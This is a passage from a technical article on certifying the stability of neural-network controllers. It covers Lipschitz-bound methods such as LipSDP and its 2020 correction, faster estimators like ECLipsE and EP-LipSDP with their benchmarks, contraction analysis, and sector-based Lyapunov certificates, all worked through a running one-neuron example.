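
The first term stays at or below zero only if λ ≥ 0.25. The last term requires ℓ² ≥ λ, because the middle term vanishes when q = Δx. The smallest ℓ² is therefore 0.25, which gives ℓ = 0.5, the true constant. With this bound, the product of the gains around the shifted loop is 0.5, so the loop passes the small-gain test. The same network failed when ℓ was calculated as the norm product.

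Syed and Hu show that a particular choice of multipliers always satisfies the matrix inequality with ℓ equal to the norm product, so LipSDP's bound is never worse than the norm product. In this example, that choice is λ = 0.5 with ℓ² = 1. The same λ also allows ℓ² = 0.5, and lowering λ to 0.25 gives the rest of LipSDP's improvement over the norm product.

The matrix inequality can also include loop shifting directly, which avoids adding neurons just to represent the linear part. The remainder r(x) = 0.5x − max(0, x) has a linear term and one neuron, so its output difference is 0.5Δx − Δz. With λ = 0.5, the left side of the condition reduces to (0.25 − ℓ²)Δx², which again gives ℓ = 0.5.

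LipSDP isn't always exact. The function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but LipSDP gives 2, no better than the norm product. Its inequalities allow each neuron any slope between 0 and 1, and if both neurons had slope 1 at once, the function would have slope 2. One neuron actually switches off exactly where the other switches on, but the slope inequalities don't encode this. In −0.5|x|, the two neurons contribute slopes of opposite sign, so having both active would make the function flatter, and the missing information doesn't loosen the bound.

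### Many layers

A deeper network needs one set of slope inequalities for each hidden layer. With three hidden layers, let Δh₁, Δh₂ and Δh₃ be the differences in their outputs, let Λ₁, Λ₂ and Λ₃ hold their multipliers, and let W₄ be the output layer. The matrix becomes

| | Δx | Δh₁ | Δh₂ | Δh₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | −ℓ²I | W₁ᵀΛ₁ | 0 | 0 |
| **Δh₁** | Λ₁W₁ | −2Λ₁ | W₂ᵀΛ₂ | 0 |
| **Δh₂** | 0 | Λ₂W₂ | −2Λ₂ | W₃ᵀΛ₃ |
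| **Δh₃** | 0 | 0 | Λ₃W₃ | W₄ᵀW₄ − 2Λ₃ |

and the proof is the same as before. Mathematicians call this pattern block tridiagonal. It arises because each layer's slope inequalities involve only that layer's output and the output of the layer before it. The zeros away from the diagonal will matter when we come to speed.

Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on networks with five hidden layers that recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The bounds were nearly equal to the norm of the product of the weight matrices. LipSDP's bound can never be lower than this norm, because it must hold for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity, for which the norm is the exact Lipschitz constant. So on those networks, no method that relied on slope limits alone could have improved much on LipSDP. The paper also calls the norm a lower bound on the network's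 true Lipschitz constant. That is correct if some input puts every neuron at slope 1, as the zero input does in a tanh network without biases, but it can fail for the ReLU. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x), the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1.

### The correction to the 2019 paper

The original LipSDP paper offered three versions. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one multiplier per layer, which makes it faster and somewhat looser. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, and the paper presented it as the most accurate. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that LipSDP-Network is wrong, because its results may lie below the true Lipschitz constant.

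LipSDP's coupled inequality compares how two neurons change between two runs of the network. The original proof describes each neuron's change with a function that depends on its starting point on the activation graph, then applies a lemma that requires the same function in every neuron. The lemma does not apply when the starting points differ, because the functions then differ too. The coupling is motivated by a comparison within a single run, where all neurons use the same activation function and the slope between two neurons' points on its graph must lie between 0 and 1. That bound does not carry over to changes that start from different points.

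Pauli and colleagues give a counterexample with two ReLU neurons. Between two runs, the first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. The first output doesn't change, while the second rises by 1. The first neuron therefore has the larger change in input and the smaller change in output. The coupled expression should be nonnegative, but comes to 2 · (0 − 1) · ((1.5 − 1) − (0 − 1)) = −3. (The paper prints −2, but any negative value disproves the lemma.)

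Their second example shows how badly the bound can fail. The network

f(x) = −tanh(−x − 1) + tanh(−x + 1) − 0.5

follows the cosine to within 0.0843 between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is close to 1. Both neurons multiply x by −1, so in the coupled inequality the change in input cancels. The matrix inequality then holds for every positive ℓ, however small, and LipSDP-Network would "prove" that the function is practically constant. If an engineer entered that value in a small-gain test, the test would pass with any plant of finite gain, whether or not the loop was stable.

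Keeping Λ diagonal, with no coupling between neurons, fixes the error. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already do this and remain valid. The error did affect other work. Xue and colleagues built their faster algorithm around an adjustable amount of coupling, and later noted in a footnote that in general only the setting with no coupling certifies the Lipschitz constant. Accuracy results that older papers obtained with coupled multipliers are therefore unreliable.

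### How the cost grows

The matrix in LipSDP has one row for every input and every hidden neuron, and a standard solver has to process the whole matrix. Fazlyab and colleagues measured the running time on networks with one hidden layer. LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 neurons, 28 seconds for 1,000 and 735 seconds for 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. LipSDP-Layer was faster, but its running time grew at a similar rate, from 3 seconds to 473 over the same range.

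To get around this, they cut a deep network into short pieces, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the results. With five-layer pieces, LipSDP-Neuron handled a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes. But multiplying the pieces' bounds has the same weakness as multiplying the layers' norms, because it assumes at every cut that the worst output of one piece is also the worst input for the next.

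Xue and colleagues divided the problem without this loss. Because the large matrix is block tridiagonal, it is negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller negative semidefinite matrices, each covering two neighbouring layers. The method is called Chordal-LipSDP because the underlying theorem concerns matrices whose pattern of nonzero entries forms a chordal graph. For the largest network they tested, which had 50 layers of width 50, one constraint on a matrix with about 2,450 rows becomes 49 constraints on matrices with at most 100 rows. The bound is identical to LipSDP's, and the speedup was greatest for networks with more than 20 layers.

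Each small matrix still has to hold two full layers, so wide layers still require a lot of computation. In March 2024, Sulehman and Mu wrote in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* that they knew of no acceleration method that worked well for networks that were both deep and wide. Two methods published that year addressed this problem in different ways.

### EP-LipSDP

Wang, Hu and colleagues compute LipSDP's optimum in a different way. LipSDP constrains a matrix to be negative semidefinite, which means its largest eigenvalue is at most zero. They replace this constraint with a penalty in the objective, proportional to the largest eigenvalue whenever it is positive. If the penalty factor is large enough, violating the constraint cannot bring the objective below its original minimum, so the minimum stays the same.

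Usually nobody knows in advance how large the penalty factor must be. Wang, Hu and colleagues calculate a sufficient value by adding constraints that already hold. For example, when the input changes by size 1, no neuron in the first layer can change its output by more than the norm of its weights. These constraints don't affect the answer, but they limit the size of the solution to the dual problem, a companion optimisation problem with the same optimal value. That limit gives an explicit penalty factor. They call the result EP-LipSDP, for "exact penalty".

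Engineers can solve the new problem with the gradient methods and software they already use to train networks. Each step needs only the largest eigenvalue, which the Lanczos algorithm can estimate by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. This takes little memory because most of the matrix's entries are zero. The search can start from the norm product and improve on it for as long as the user lets it run. Wang, Hu and colleagues ran it on networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Earlier versions of LipSDP could not handle these networks. The Lanczos algorithm approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so a stability certificate needs a final check with a reliable upper bound on that eigenvalue.

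In a sample run from the code that Wang, Hu and colleagues released, the standard LipSDP solver took 47 seconds to return a Lipschitz bound of 4.82 for an MNIST classifier with 203,530 parameters. The gradient method took 10 seconds and returned a bound of 4.98, about 3% higher.

### ECLipsE and its closed-form relatives

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, work through the network one layer at a time. Their method has a geometric reading. Start with all input changes Δx of length at most 1, which fill a ball. Each layer turns this set into some complicated shape, and the method encloses the shape in an ellipsoid. If the changes entering layer k satisfy ΔhᵀMₖΔh ≤ 1, then for suitable multipliers Λₖ the slope inequalities guarantee that the changes leaving it satisfy the same condition with

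Mₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖMₖ⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ.

The calculation begins with M₁ = I. The Lipschitz bound is the largest output change possible within the ellipsoid obtained after the last hidden layer.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that working layer by layer loses nothing in itself. The large LipSDP inequality holds exactly when all the small conditions hold for the same multipliers. Any loss comes from having to fix each Λₖ before seeing what the later layers will do. ECLipsE chooses Λₖ with a small semidefinite program that looks one layer ahead. ECLipsE-Fast doesn't look ahead and uses a formula,

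Λₖ = I / ‖WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ‖,

so it needs no semidefinite program at all.

For −0.5|x|, the formula gives Λ₁ = 0.5 I. The matrix M₂ then has 0.75 on its diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere, and the bound is √0.5, or about 0.71. Syed and Hu noticed that ECLipsE-Fast remains valid when its Λₖ is multiplied by any number c between 0 and 2, a version they call ECLipsE-SN. In the example, the bound becomes √(0.5/c), which falls towards the true value of 0.5 as c approaches 2.

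| Method | Bound on ℓ for the remainder | Product with the shifted plant's gain of 1 | Small-gain test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 1.00 | 1.00 | fails |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.71 | 0.71 | passes |
| ECLipsE-SN with c = 1.3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | passes |
| ECLipsE-SN with c = 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | passes |
| ECLipsE | 0.50 | 0.50 | passes |
| LipSDP | 0.50 | 0.50 | passes |

ECLipsE matches LipSDP here because with one hidden layer, looking one layer ahead means seeing the whole network.

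Syed and Hu derived three more formulas. ECLipsE-GC and ECLipsE-GCS replace the spectral norm with sums of absolute values along the rows of a matrix, which are quicker to compute, and ECLipsE-Shift subtracts the diagonal of the matrix before taking the norm. All of them give valid upper bounds, but none is best for every network, so an engineer can compute them all and keep the smallest.

### Benchmarks

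Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that, for n hidden layers of m neurons each, computation time grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth should therefore make LipSDP take about 16 times as long and the other two twice as long.

In the ECLipsE experiments on random networks with 80 neurons per layer and a 15-minute limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while both ECLipsE methods still finished at 100. Wherever they could be compared, the ECLipsE and LipSDP bounds were very close. ECLipsE-Fast was thousands of times faster than LipSDP-Layer and handled 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 15.6 seconds. ECLipsE itself is still slow on wide networks, and it exceeded a 30-minute limit on 50-layer networks once the width reached 300.

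The same experiments included CPLip, an older method by Combettes and Pesquet whose running time grows exponentially with the number of layers. It gave the tightest bounds on the smaller random networks but returned no bound for networks with more than 20 layers. Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP-Neuron tighter than CPLip on their MNIST networks, so the ranking at small sizes seems to depend on the network.

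The results for EP-LipSDP are harder to reconcile. Xu and Sivaranjani ran its published implementation, LipDiff, on their random networks and got bounds 10 to 100 times the norm product at moderate sizes, and 10,000 to a million times at 50 layers. In theory, EP-LipSDP has the same optimum as LipSDP and can start from the norm product, but a gradient method that ends early may stop far from the optimum. The penalty factor probably makes this worse. It contains products of squared layer norms, which can be so large in a deep network that even a tiny positive eigenvalue adds a great deal to the bound. An engineer can guard against such failures by also computing the norm product and keeping the smaller bound.

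Syed and Hu compared their formulas with ECLipsE-Fast on the three-layer MNIST networks from the ECLipsE paper. The table gives the ECLipsE-Fast bound and the percentage by which each formula lowers or raises it:

| Neurons per layer | Bound from ECLipsE-Fast | Change with SN | Change with GC | Change with GCS | Change with Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.79 | −7.4% | −3.0% | −5.7% | −7.8% |
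| 200 | 19.66 | −1.9% | +4.7% | −1.9% | −3.2% |
| 300 | 19.50 | −3.8% | +6.8% | −1.5% | −5.4% |
| 400 | 19.92 | −4.4% | +7.3% | 0% | −5.0% |

ECLipsE-Shift gives the lowest bound on all four networks. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, ECLipsE-GC did best and reduced the bound from 74.57 to 67.64, about 9%. The best value of c also varies. Setting c = 1.3 in ECLipsE-SN improved every MNIST result but worsened the bounds for the deep random networks. These gains are modest but require almost no extra time.

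As of September 2026 the choice of methods was much the same. Wang, Seiler and colleagues use all of these estimators in their work on scalable stability tests. They treat EP-LipSDP as the way to reach LipSDP's optimum with less memory, and ECLipsE as nearly as tight in practice but without a guarantee of optimality. They describe ECLipsE-Fast and its variants as looser, with memory use and running time that barely change with depth. All of these methods approximate or solve the 2019 program, as corrected in 2020. Replacing that program may gain little, because earlier theoretical work, according to Wang, Hu and colleagues, suggests that semidefinite programming is probably the best that any polynomial-time method can do. Restricting the inputs to a region can still give a tighter bound, but that bound holds only while the state stays in the region.

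Computation time is not the main difficulty for many controllers. The spacecraft controller described earlier has 512 hidden neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues computed a bound for a network with 500 in about 5 seconds, although theirs had a single hidden layer. LipSDP-Neuron is practical for checking one finished controller of that size. The faster methods become necessary when the controller processes images, or when the bound must be recomputed as training changes the weights.

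## Incremental stability and contraction of the closed loop

The small-gain proof on signals shows that the squared gaps between two trajectories have a finite sum. It doesn't show how fast the trajectories approach each other, or whether any measure of the gap shrinks at every step. A state-space version of the test, written as a linear matrix inequality, shows both.

### A matrix inequality for the gap

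Take two trajectories x and x′ of the loop x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + d(k) with u = f(x), and let both have the same disturbance d. Write δx for the difference between their states and δu for the difference between their control inputs. The disturbance cancels, which leaves

δx(k+1) = A δx(k) + B δu(k).

The network's biases cancel too. The only thing this test uses about the controller is its Lipschitz inequality, |δu| ≤ ℓ|δx|.

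Now measure the gap by V(δx) = δxᵀPδx, where P is a positive definite matrix still to be found. V should fall whenever δu obeys the Lipschitz inequality. For this it is enough that

V(δx(k+1)) − V(δx(k)) + |δx(k)|² − |δu(k)|²/ℓ² < 0

for all δx(k) and δu(k) that are not both zero. The last two terms add up to something nonnegative for every pair the controller can produce, so the change in V must be negative. Substituting the equation for δx(k+1) gives a quadratic expression with these coefficients:

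| | δx | δu |
|---|---|---|
| **δx** | AᵀPA − P + I | AᵀPB |
| **δu** | BᵀPA | BᵀPB − I/ℓ² |

The small-gain LMI, which Wang and colleagues also use, requires this matrix to be negative definite. P and 1/ℓ² enter it linearly, so a semidefinite program can find the largest ℓ for which the condition holds. The size of the matrix depends on the number of states and control inputs, not on the number of neurons in the controller. For the docking spacecraft, which has four states and two forces, the matrix has six rows, plus a few more once thruster errors and disturbances are included.

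For the running plant x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + u(k), the diagonal entries are 1 − 0.75P and P − 1/ℓ², and the off-diagonal entry is 0.5P. The matrix is negative definite when P > 4/3 and

1/ℓ² > P + P²/(3P − 4).

The right-hand side is smallest at P = 2, where it equals 4, so the test accepts ℓ < 0.5. Other choices of P give stricter limits, such as 0.41 for P = 1.5 and 0.46 for P = 3. With P = 2 and ℓ = 0.5, the quadratic expression becomes −0.5(δx − 2δu)². It is zero when δu = 0.5 δx, which holds for the borderline controller u = 0.5x.

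The controller −max(0, x) has ℓ = 1 and fails the test, as it did in the signal version. After loop shifting, A = 0 and the remainder has ℓ = 0.5. The matrix is diagonal with entries 1 − P and P − 4. Any P between 1 and 4 makes both entries negative, which proves that all trajectories converge to each other.

### The same limit in the frequency domain

The limit of 0.5 is the reciprocal of the plant's gain of 2, and the same relation holds for every linear plant. If the LMI holds and the gap starts at zero, adding the inequality over all steps cancels the intermediate V terms and leaves a sum of |δx|² smaller than the sum of |δu|²/ℓ². The plant's gain γ is therefore below 1/ℓ, which is the small-gain condition.

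Conversely, if the plant is stable and γℓ < 1, some matrix P satisfies the inequality. For each starting gap, let V be the largest value that the sum of |δx|² − |δu|²/ℓ² over all future steps can reach, over all choices of δu. The condition γℓ < 1 keeps V finite. Because the plant is linear, V is a quadratic function of the starting gap, and its coefficients form a matrix P that satisfies the inequality after a tiny adjustment to make it strict. In the running example, this P approaches 2 as ℓ approaches 0.5.

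Control engineers call this equivalence the bounded real lemma and usually state it in terms of frequencies. A linear plant responds to a sinusoidal input of frequency ω with a sinusoid of the same frequency, and the matrix (e^{iω}I − A)⁻¹B gives the amplification. The plant's gain is the largest norm of this matrix over all frequencies. For the plant in our running example, the amplification is 1/|e^{iω} − 0.5|, which falls from 2 for a constant input to 2/3 for an input that changes sign at every step. The LMI has a solution exactly when A is stable and ℓ times the plant's gain is below one.

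So the LMI covers the same linear plants as the signal version. Its practical advantages are that it replaces a search over infinitely many frequencies with one finite calculation and produces the matrix P.

### Contraction in the distance defined by P

Because the matrix inequality is strict, Wang and colleagues can show that V(δx(k+1)) ≤ (1 − ε) V(δx(k)) for some ε between 0 and 1. The distance between two states, measured as √V, is therefore multiplied by at most √(1 − ε) at every step, so the loop is contracting. Euclidean distance decays at the same exponential rate, although it may first grow by up to a constant factor that depends on P.

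An engineer can also require a particular rate. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, write the condition V(next state) ≤ ρV(state) as a matrix inequality, with V measured from a known equilibrium. The same inequality applies to pairs of trajectories if the second trajectory replaces the equilibrium. For the plant in the running example, the smallest contraction factor provable from ℓ alone is 0.5 + ℓ before the shift. After the shift, it is the remainder's ℓ, 0.5, which is the loop's true rate.

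In one dimension P only rescales ordinary distance. To see why a weighted distance helps, let the state of the running loop drive a second state,

y(k+1) = 0.5 y(k) + x(k).

If two trajectories start with the same y and with positive values of x that differ by 1, then after one step y differs by 1 and x by 0.5. The Euclidean distance between them grows from 1 to 1.12, but V = δy² + 16 δx² falls from 16 to 5. For every pair of trajectories, √V shrinks by more than a third at every step. V weights x more heavily because a gap in x affects the later gap in y.

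### Angeli, Lohmiller and Slotine

Two older papers supply most of the theory. Angeli (2002), in *A Lyapunov approach to incremental stability properties*, used Lyapunov functions V(x, x′) of two states, which decrease as a pair of trajectories evolves. The quadratic V above is a special case. The associated definition, incremental input-to-state stability, appears in Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), *Neural Incremental Input-to-State Stable Control Lyapunov Functions for Unknown Continuous-time Systems*. It bounds the gap at each time by the sum of two terms. One depends on the initial gap and fades with time, and the other depends on the largest difference between the two external inputs. For the running loop with disturbances d and d′, the bound is

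|x(k) − x′(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ |x(0) − x′(0)| + 2 max |d − d′|.

This bound uses the peak of the disturbance rather than its energy, so it also covers disturbances that never die out. The bound is closely related to the incremental gain. Chaffey and colleagues note that, for a dynamical system, a finite incremental gain is equivalent to asymptotic stability of every input–output trajectory, provided that inputs can reach every state and every state can be determined from the outputs.

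Lohmiller and Slotine (1998), in *On contraction analysis for non-linear systems*, compared infinitesimally close trajectories. The difference between two such trajectories obeys a linear equation whose matrix is the Jacobian of the dynamics. If neighbouring trajectories approach each other everywhere, distant ones do too, because a chain of neighbouring trajectories connects them. Distance can also be measured with a matrix M(x) that varies with the state. M is then called a contraction metric, and the distance between two states is the length, under M, of the shortest path between them.

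### Testing the slopes of the whole loop

The Jacobian gives a more direct test than the small-gain LMI. One step of the closed loop maps x to F(x) = A x + B f(x) + d, and its Jacobian is A + B J(x), where J(x) is the Jacobian of the network. If the norm of A + B J(x), measured in the distance defined by P, is at most c < 1 at every x, then each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most c. This is because F maps each short piece of the straight line between them to a piece at most c times as long. The argument also holds for a ReLU network, since the line crosses only finitely many of its kinks.

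In the running example, the Jacobian is 0.5 when the neuron is off and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 when it is on, so the loop passes the test with c = 0.5 without loop shifting. The unstable plant x(k+1) = 1.5 x(k) + u(k) also passes with its controller of slopes −1 and −2, because the Jacobian is again 0.5 or −0.5. The test adds the slopes of plant and controller before taking the absolute value, so slopes of opposite sign partly cancel.

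The small-gain LMI is a stricter test of the same kind. It has a solution exactly when a single matrix P defines a norm in which A + BJ shrinks distances for every matrix J of norm up to ℓ. In the running example, these matrices include the slope +1, which the controller never has and which would give a Jacobian of 1.5.

The direct test is difficult because it must cover every Jacobian of the network. A ReLU network has one for each pattern of active neurons, and a tanh network has infinitely many.

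Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022), in *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*, give a slope condition for networks with piecewise-linear activations. In each region where the same ReLU neurons are active, the network equals Hx + b for a fixed matrix H and vector b. According to their theorem, the loop is globally stable if

‖A + BH‖ + |Bb| / |x| < 1

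for every x in every region. Their proof treats the left side as a local Lipschitz constant of the loop and applies Banach's theorem. This is not quite right. The left side bounds |F(x)|/|x|, so it measures whether the state moves closer to the origin, and the offset b has no effect on the distance between two trajectories in the same region. For ReLU networks the conclusion survives anyway. There are finitely many regions, and if the first term alone is below one in all of them, F is a contraction.

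The second term therefore makes the test needlessly strict. If we add a bias of 1 to the controller's output in the running example, the left side becomes 0.5 + 1/|x|, which exceeds 1 when |x| < 2. The loop then fails the test even though the gap between any two trajectories still halves at every step.

The theorem also uses only ordinary distance, so it cannot certify the two-state loop with x and y, whose Jacobian has an ordinary norm of 1.21. Drgoňa and colleagues observed a related effect in an experiment with a double integrator, a two-state plant that is unstable without control. The trained policy brought the simulated trajectories to the origin, but a map of the state space showed regions where the state's norm grew in a single step.

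### Contraction tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work allows nonlinear plants and trains a neural network to represent the metric M(x). For a closed loop in continuous time, ẋ = g(x), Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, states Lohmiller and Slotine's condition as

M(x) Dg(x) + Dg(x)ᵀ M(x) + Ṁ(x) ≼ −2c M(x),

where Dg is the Jacobian of g, Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory, and ≼ means that the left side minus the right side is negative semidefinite. If this holds everywhere, distances fall at least as fast as e^{−ct}. The difficulty is checking it at infinitely many states.

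One way to certify incremental stability is to check sampled states and use Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. Basu and colleagues do this for plants with unknown equations. They train a controller together with an incremental Lyapunov function, and add a condition that keeps the state inside the sampled region. Their examples include a one-link robot arm, a jet engine model and a rotating spacecraft. The number of samples is the obstacle for larger plants, because a grid with ten points per axis has ten billion points when the plant has ten states.

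Davydov avoids sampling by checking whole boxes of states. Given a range for each state variable, interval arithmetic produces a range for every neuron's input, then for its slope, and then for every entry of the matrix in the contraction condition. Davydov builds a single matrix from these ranges. If its largest eigenvalue is zero or negative, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, Davydov splits the box into smaller ones, which give tighter ranges.

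Davydov used the test during training on an inverted pendulum, starting with a tiny region around the upright position and enlarging it each time the test passed. The final region extended about 160 degrees to either side of upright. The motor's torque limit was four times the largest torque that gravity can exert. Davydov set c = 0 in the formulas for simplicity, which guarantees only that distances between trajectories don't grow. Proving exponential convergence requires a positive c, which the method allows.

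*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) rearranges the contraction condition so that interval arithmetic gives tighter ranges. Interval arithmetic treats repeated appearances of a variable as independent, so it gives x − x the range from −1 to 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. The rearrangement reduces such repetition. In a one-dimensional example, the standard form gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which fails to show that the expression is never positive. The rearranged form gives a range from −5 to 0, which does show this.

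These changes also reduce the work that follows. A 10-by-10 matrix with a range for every entry has over 10³⁰ extreme cases, but a known theorem shows that checking 1,024 of them is enough, though this number doubles with each extra state. With these changes, training and certifying a controller for a ten-state quadrotor took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation time.

In *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found a contraction condition that needs neither matrix inequalities nor the Jacobian of the dynamics. They checked it with α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier, and obtained what they describe as the first verified neural contraction metric for a pendulum under neural state feedback.

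All of these certificates hold on a limited region, whereas the small-gain LMI with a global Lipschitz bound covers every state. As Harapanahalli and colleagues point out, a contraction condition on a region bounds the distance between two trajectories only while both trajectories and a shortest path between them stay in that region. An engineer therefore also has to show that trajectories don't leave the region.

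### What pairwise convergence provides

A proof about pairs of trajectories doesn't require solving a nonlinear equation to find where the biases have put the equilibrium. If the loop doesn't change with time and contracts over the whole state space, a unique equilibrium exists and every trajectory converges to it, by Banach's theorem. With a bias of 1 on the controller's output, the loop in the running example goes from 0 to 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and on towards 2/3. Because the loop contracts, trajectories from all other starting states also converge to 2/3.

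Contraction also helps a controller follow a planned trajectory. Suppose a planned trajectory x′ with control inputs u′ satisfies the plant's equations. Harapanahalli and colleagues apply the input u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′, where π is the trained network. When x = x′, the two network terms cancel and the plant receives u′, so the plan is itself a trajectory of the closed loop. Contraction then makes other trajectories converge to it. The method requires the control input to enter the plant's equations linearly and places an extra condition on the metric, but it needs only two network evaluations to compute each input.

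The matrix inequality can also bound the effect of disturbances. In the running loop, two trajectories with disturbances d and d′ satisfy |δx(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|δx(k)| + |δd(k)|. With V = 2δx², a short calculation gives

V(δx(k+1)) − V(δx(k)) ≤ 4 δd(k)² − δx(k)².

Summing over steps shows that the energy of δx is at most 4 times the energy of δd, plus a term 2 δx(0)² that accounts for the different starting states. The incremental gain is therefore at most √4 = 2, the same bound that the small-gain theorem gave after loop shifting. Wang and colleagues extend the small-gain LMI in the same way, adding the squared gain as an unknown, and the bounds for the docking spacecraft came from this version.

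Trajectories can converge to each other without converging to the state the engineer wants. For example, a controller whose bias holds a room at 30 degrees instead of 20 can pass the test. Trajectories can also converge to each other while growing without limit if the disturbance is unbounded, as all trajectories of the running loop do when d(k) = k.

### Trajectories that move together without settling

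Trajectories can also fail to settle when there is no disturbance at all, if part of the plant changes with time. Wang and colleagues prove this with a one-dimensional counterexample,

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + b + β(k) x(k).

The constant b is the output of a trivial network that has a bias but doesn't use its input. The factor β(k) represents an uncertain part of the plant and alternates between 0.2 at even steps and 0.1 at odd steps. The state is therefore multiplied by 0.7 and 0.6 in turn, with b added each time. The loop satisfies the full matrix inequality, which keeps every neuron as a separate variable, so a crude Lipschitz bound isn't the reason the state fails to settle.

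With b = 1, trajectories from 0 and 10 behave as follows:

| k | x(k) from x(0) = 0 | x(k) from x(0) = 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 5.06 | 2.94 |
| 4 | 2.27 | 4.04 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 2.758 | 2.760 | 0.002 |
| 21 | 2.931 | 2.932 | 0.001 |

The gap between the two trajectories vanishes, but both end up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. They cannot settle at a single point, because that point would have to satisfy x = 0.7x + 1 at even steps and x = 0.6x + 1 at odd steps, and the solutions are 3.33 and 2.5 respectively.

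If we also assume that at least one trajectory converges to a point, then all trajectories converge to that point, because they all approach one another. Wang and colleagues note that assuming an equilibrium at the origin, as some earlier work does, has the same effect, because a trajectory that starts there stays there. A time-invariant loop without disturbance doesn't need the assumption, because Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists.

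Without the extra assumption, Wang and colleagues still prove that trajectories stay bounded when the disturbance is zero, provided that the uncertain part of the plant satisfies a somewhat stronger constraint that gives recent steps more weight than old ones. They compare V(x), now measured from zero, with the combined size of the network's biases, and show that the biases can keep the state away from zero but can't make it grow without bound. The alternating loop meets this stronger constraint, so its trajectories stay bounded from every starting state.

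## Comparison with sector-based Lyapunov certificates

*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) keeps every neuron in the analysis instead of reducing the network to its Lipschitz constant, and searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function around a known equilibrium.

### A sector for every neuron

Let vᵢ be the input to neuron i and zᵢ = φ(vᵢ) its output. Yin and colleagues collect the network's weights and constant biases in one matrix, which separates them from the activation functions, the only nonlinear part of the network.

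Feeding the equilibrium state x* through the network gives each neuron's equilibrium input vᵢ* and output zᵢ*. Write Δvᵢ = vᵢ − vᵢ* and Δzᵢ = zᵢ − zᵢ*. The sector bound

(Δzᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0

keeps Δzᵢ between αᵢΔvᵢ and βᵢΔvᵢ. For tanh around zero, the limits are 0 and 1 if the input can be anything. If the input stays between −1 and 1, the lower limit rises to tanh(1) = 0.76. Yin and colleagues obtain such local limits by choosing a range for the inputs of the first layer and calculating the resulting ranges layer by layer.

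They measure distance from the equilibrium by V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), give each neuron a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, and require

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + 2 Σ λᵢ (Δzᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δzᵢ) < 0

for all values of x − x* and Δz that are not all zero. The sum is nonnegative for every combination that the network can produce within the chosen ranges, so V must fall. P and the weights λᵢ enter linearly, which makes the requirement an LMI.

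Further LMIs keep the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 inside the region where the first layer's inputs stay in range. A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid can't leave it, because V decreases, so the sector bounds stay valid and the trajectory converges to x*. Narrowing the range tightens the sectors but leaves less room for the ellipsoid, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

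Some plants require local sectors. If αᵢ = 0 for every neuron, the inequality must also hold when no neuron responds, so an unstable plant fails the test for the same reason as in the gain test. A positive αᵢ excludes this case by guaranteeing a minimum response from the neuron.

Yin and colleagues applied the method to an inverted pendulum. They trained the controller, a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. For the proof, they assumed first-layer inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, where tanh is almost linear and its sector runs from 0.997 to 1. The proof certified an ellipsoid of starting states around the upright position, all within 42 degrees of it. It also accounts for the motor's torque limit of 0.7 newton-metres.

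A proof about a single equilibrium can use a smaller bound on the pendulum's own nonlinearity than a proof about pairs of trajectories. Gravity acts through sin(θ), where θ is the angle from upright, and Yin and colleagues treat the difference θ − sin(θ) as an uncertainty. Within 42 degrees, this difference is at most 0.087 times θ, and a proof about the upright position can use that bound. The slope of the difference reaches 0.255, which a proof about pairs of trajectories has to allow for.

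### The running example without loop shifting

The controller in the running example has one neuron, z = max(0, x), and its output is u = −z. Its sector from 0 to 1 gives z(x − z) ≥ 0. With P = 1 and λ = 1, the left side of the Lyapunov condition is

(0.5x − z)² − x² + 2z(x − z) = −0.75x² + xz − z²,

which has the coefficient matrix

| | x | z |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| **z** | 0.5 | −1 |

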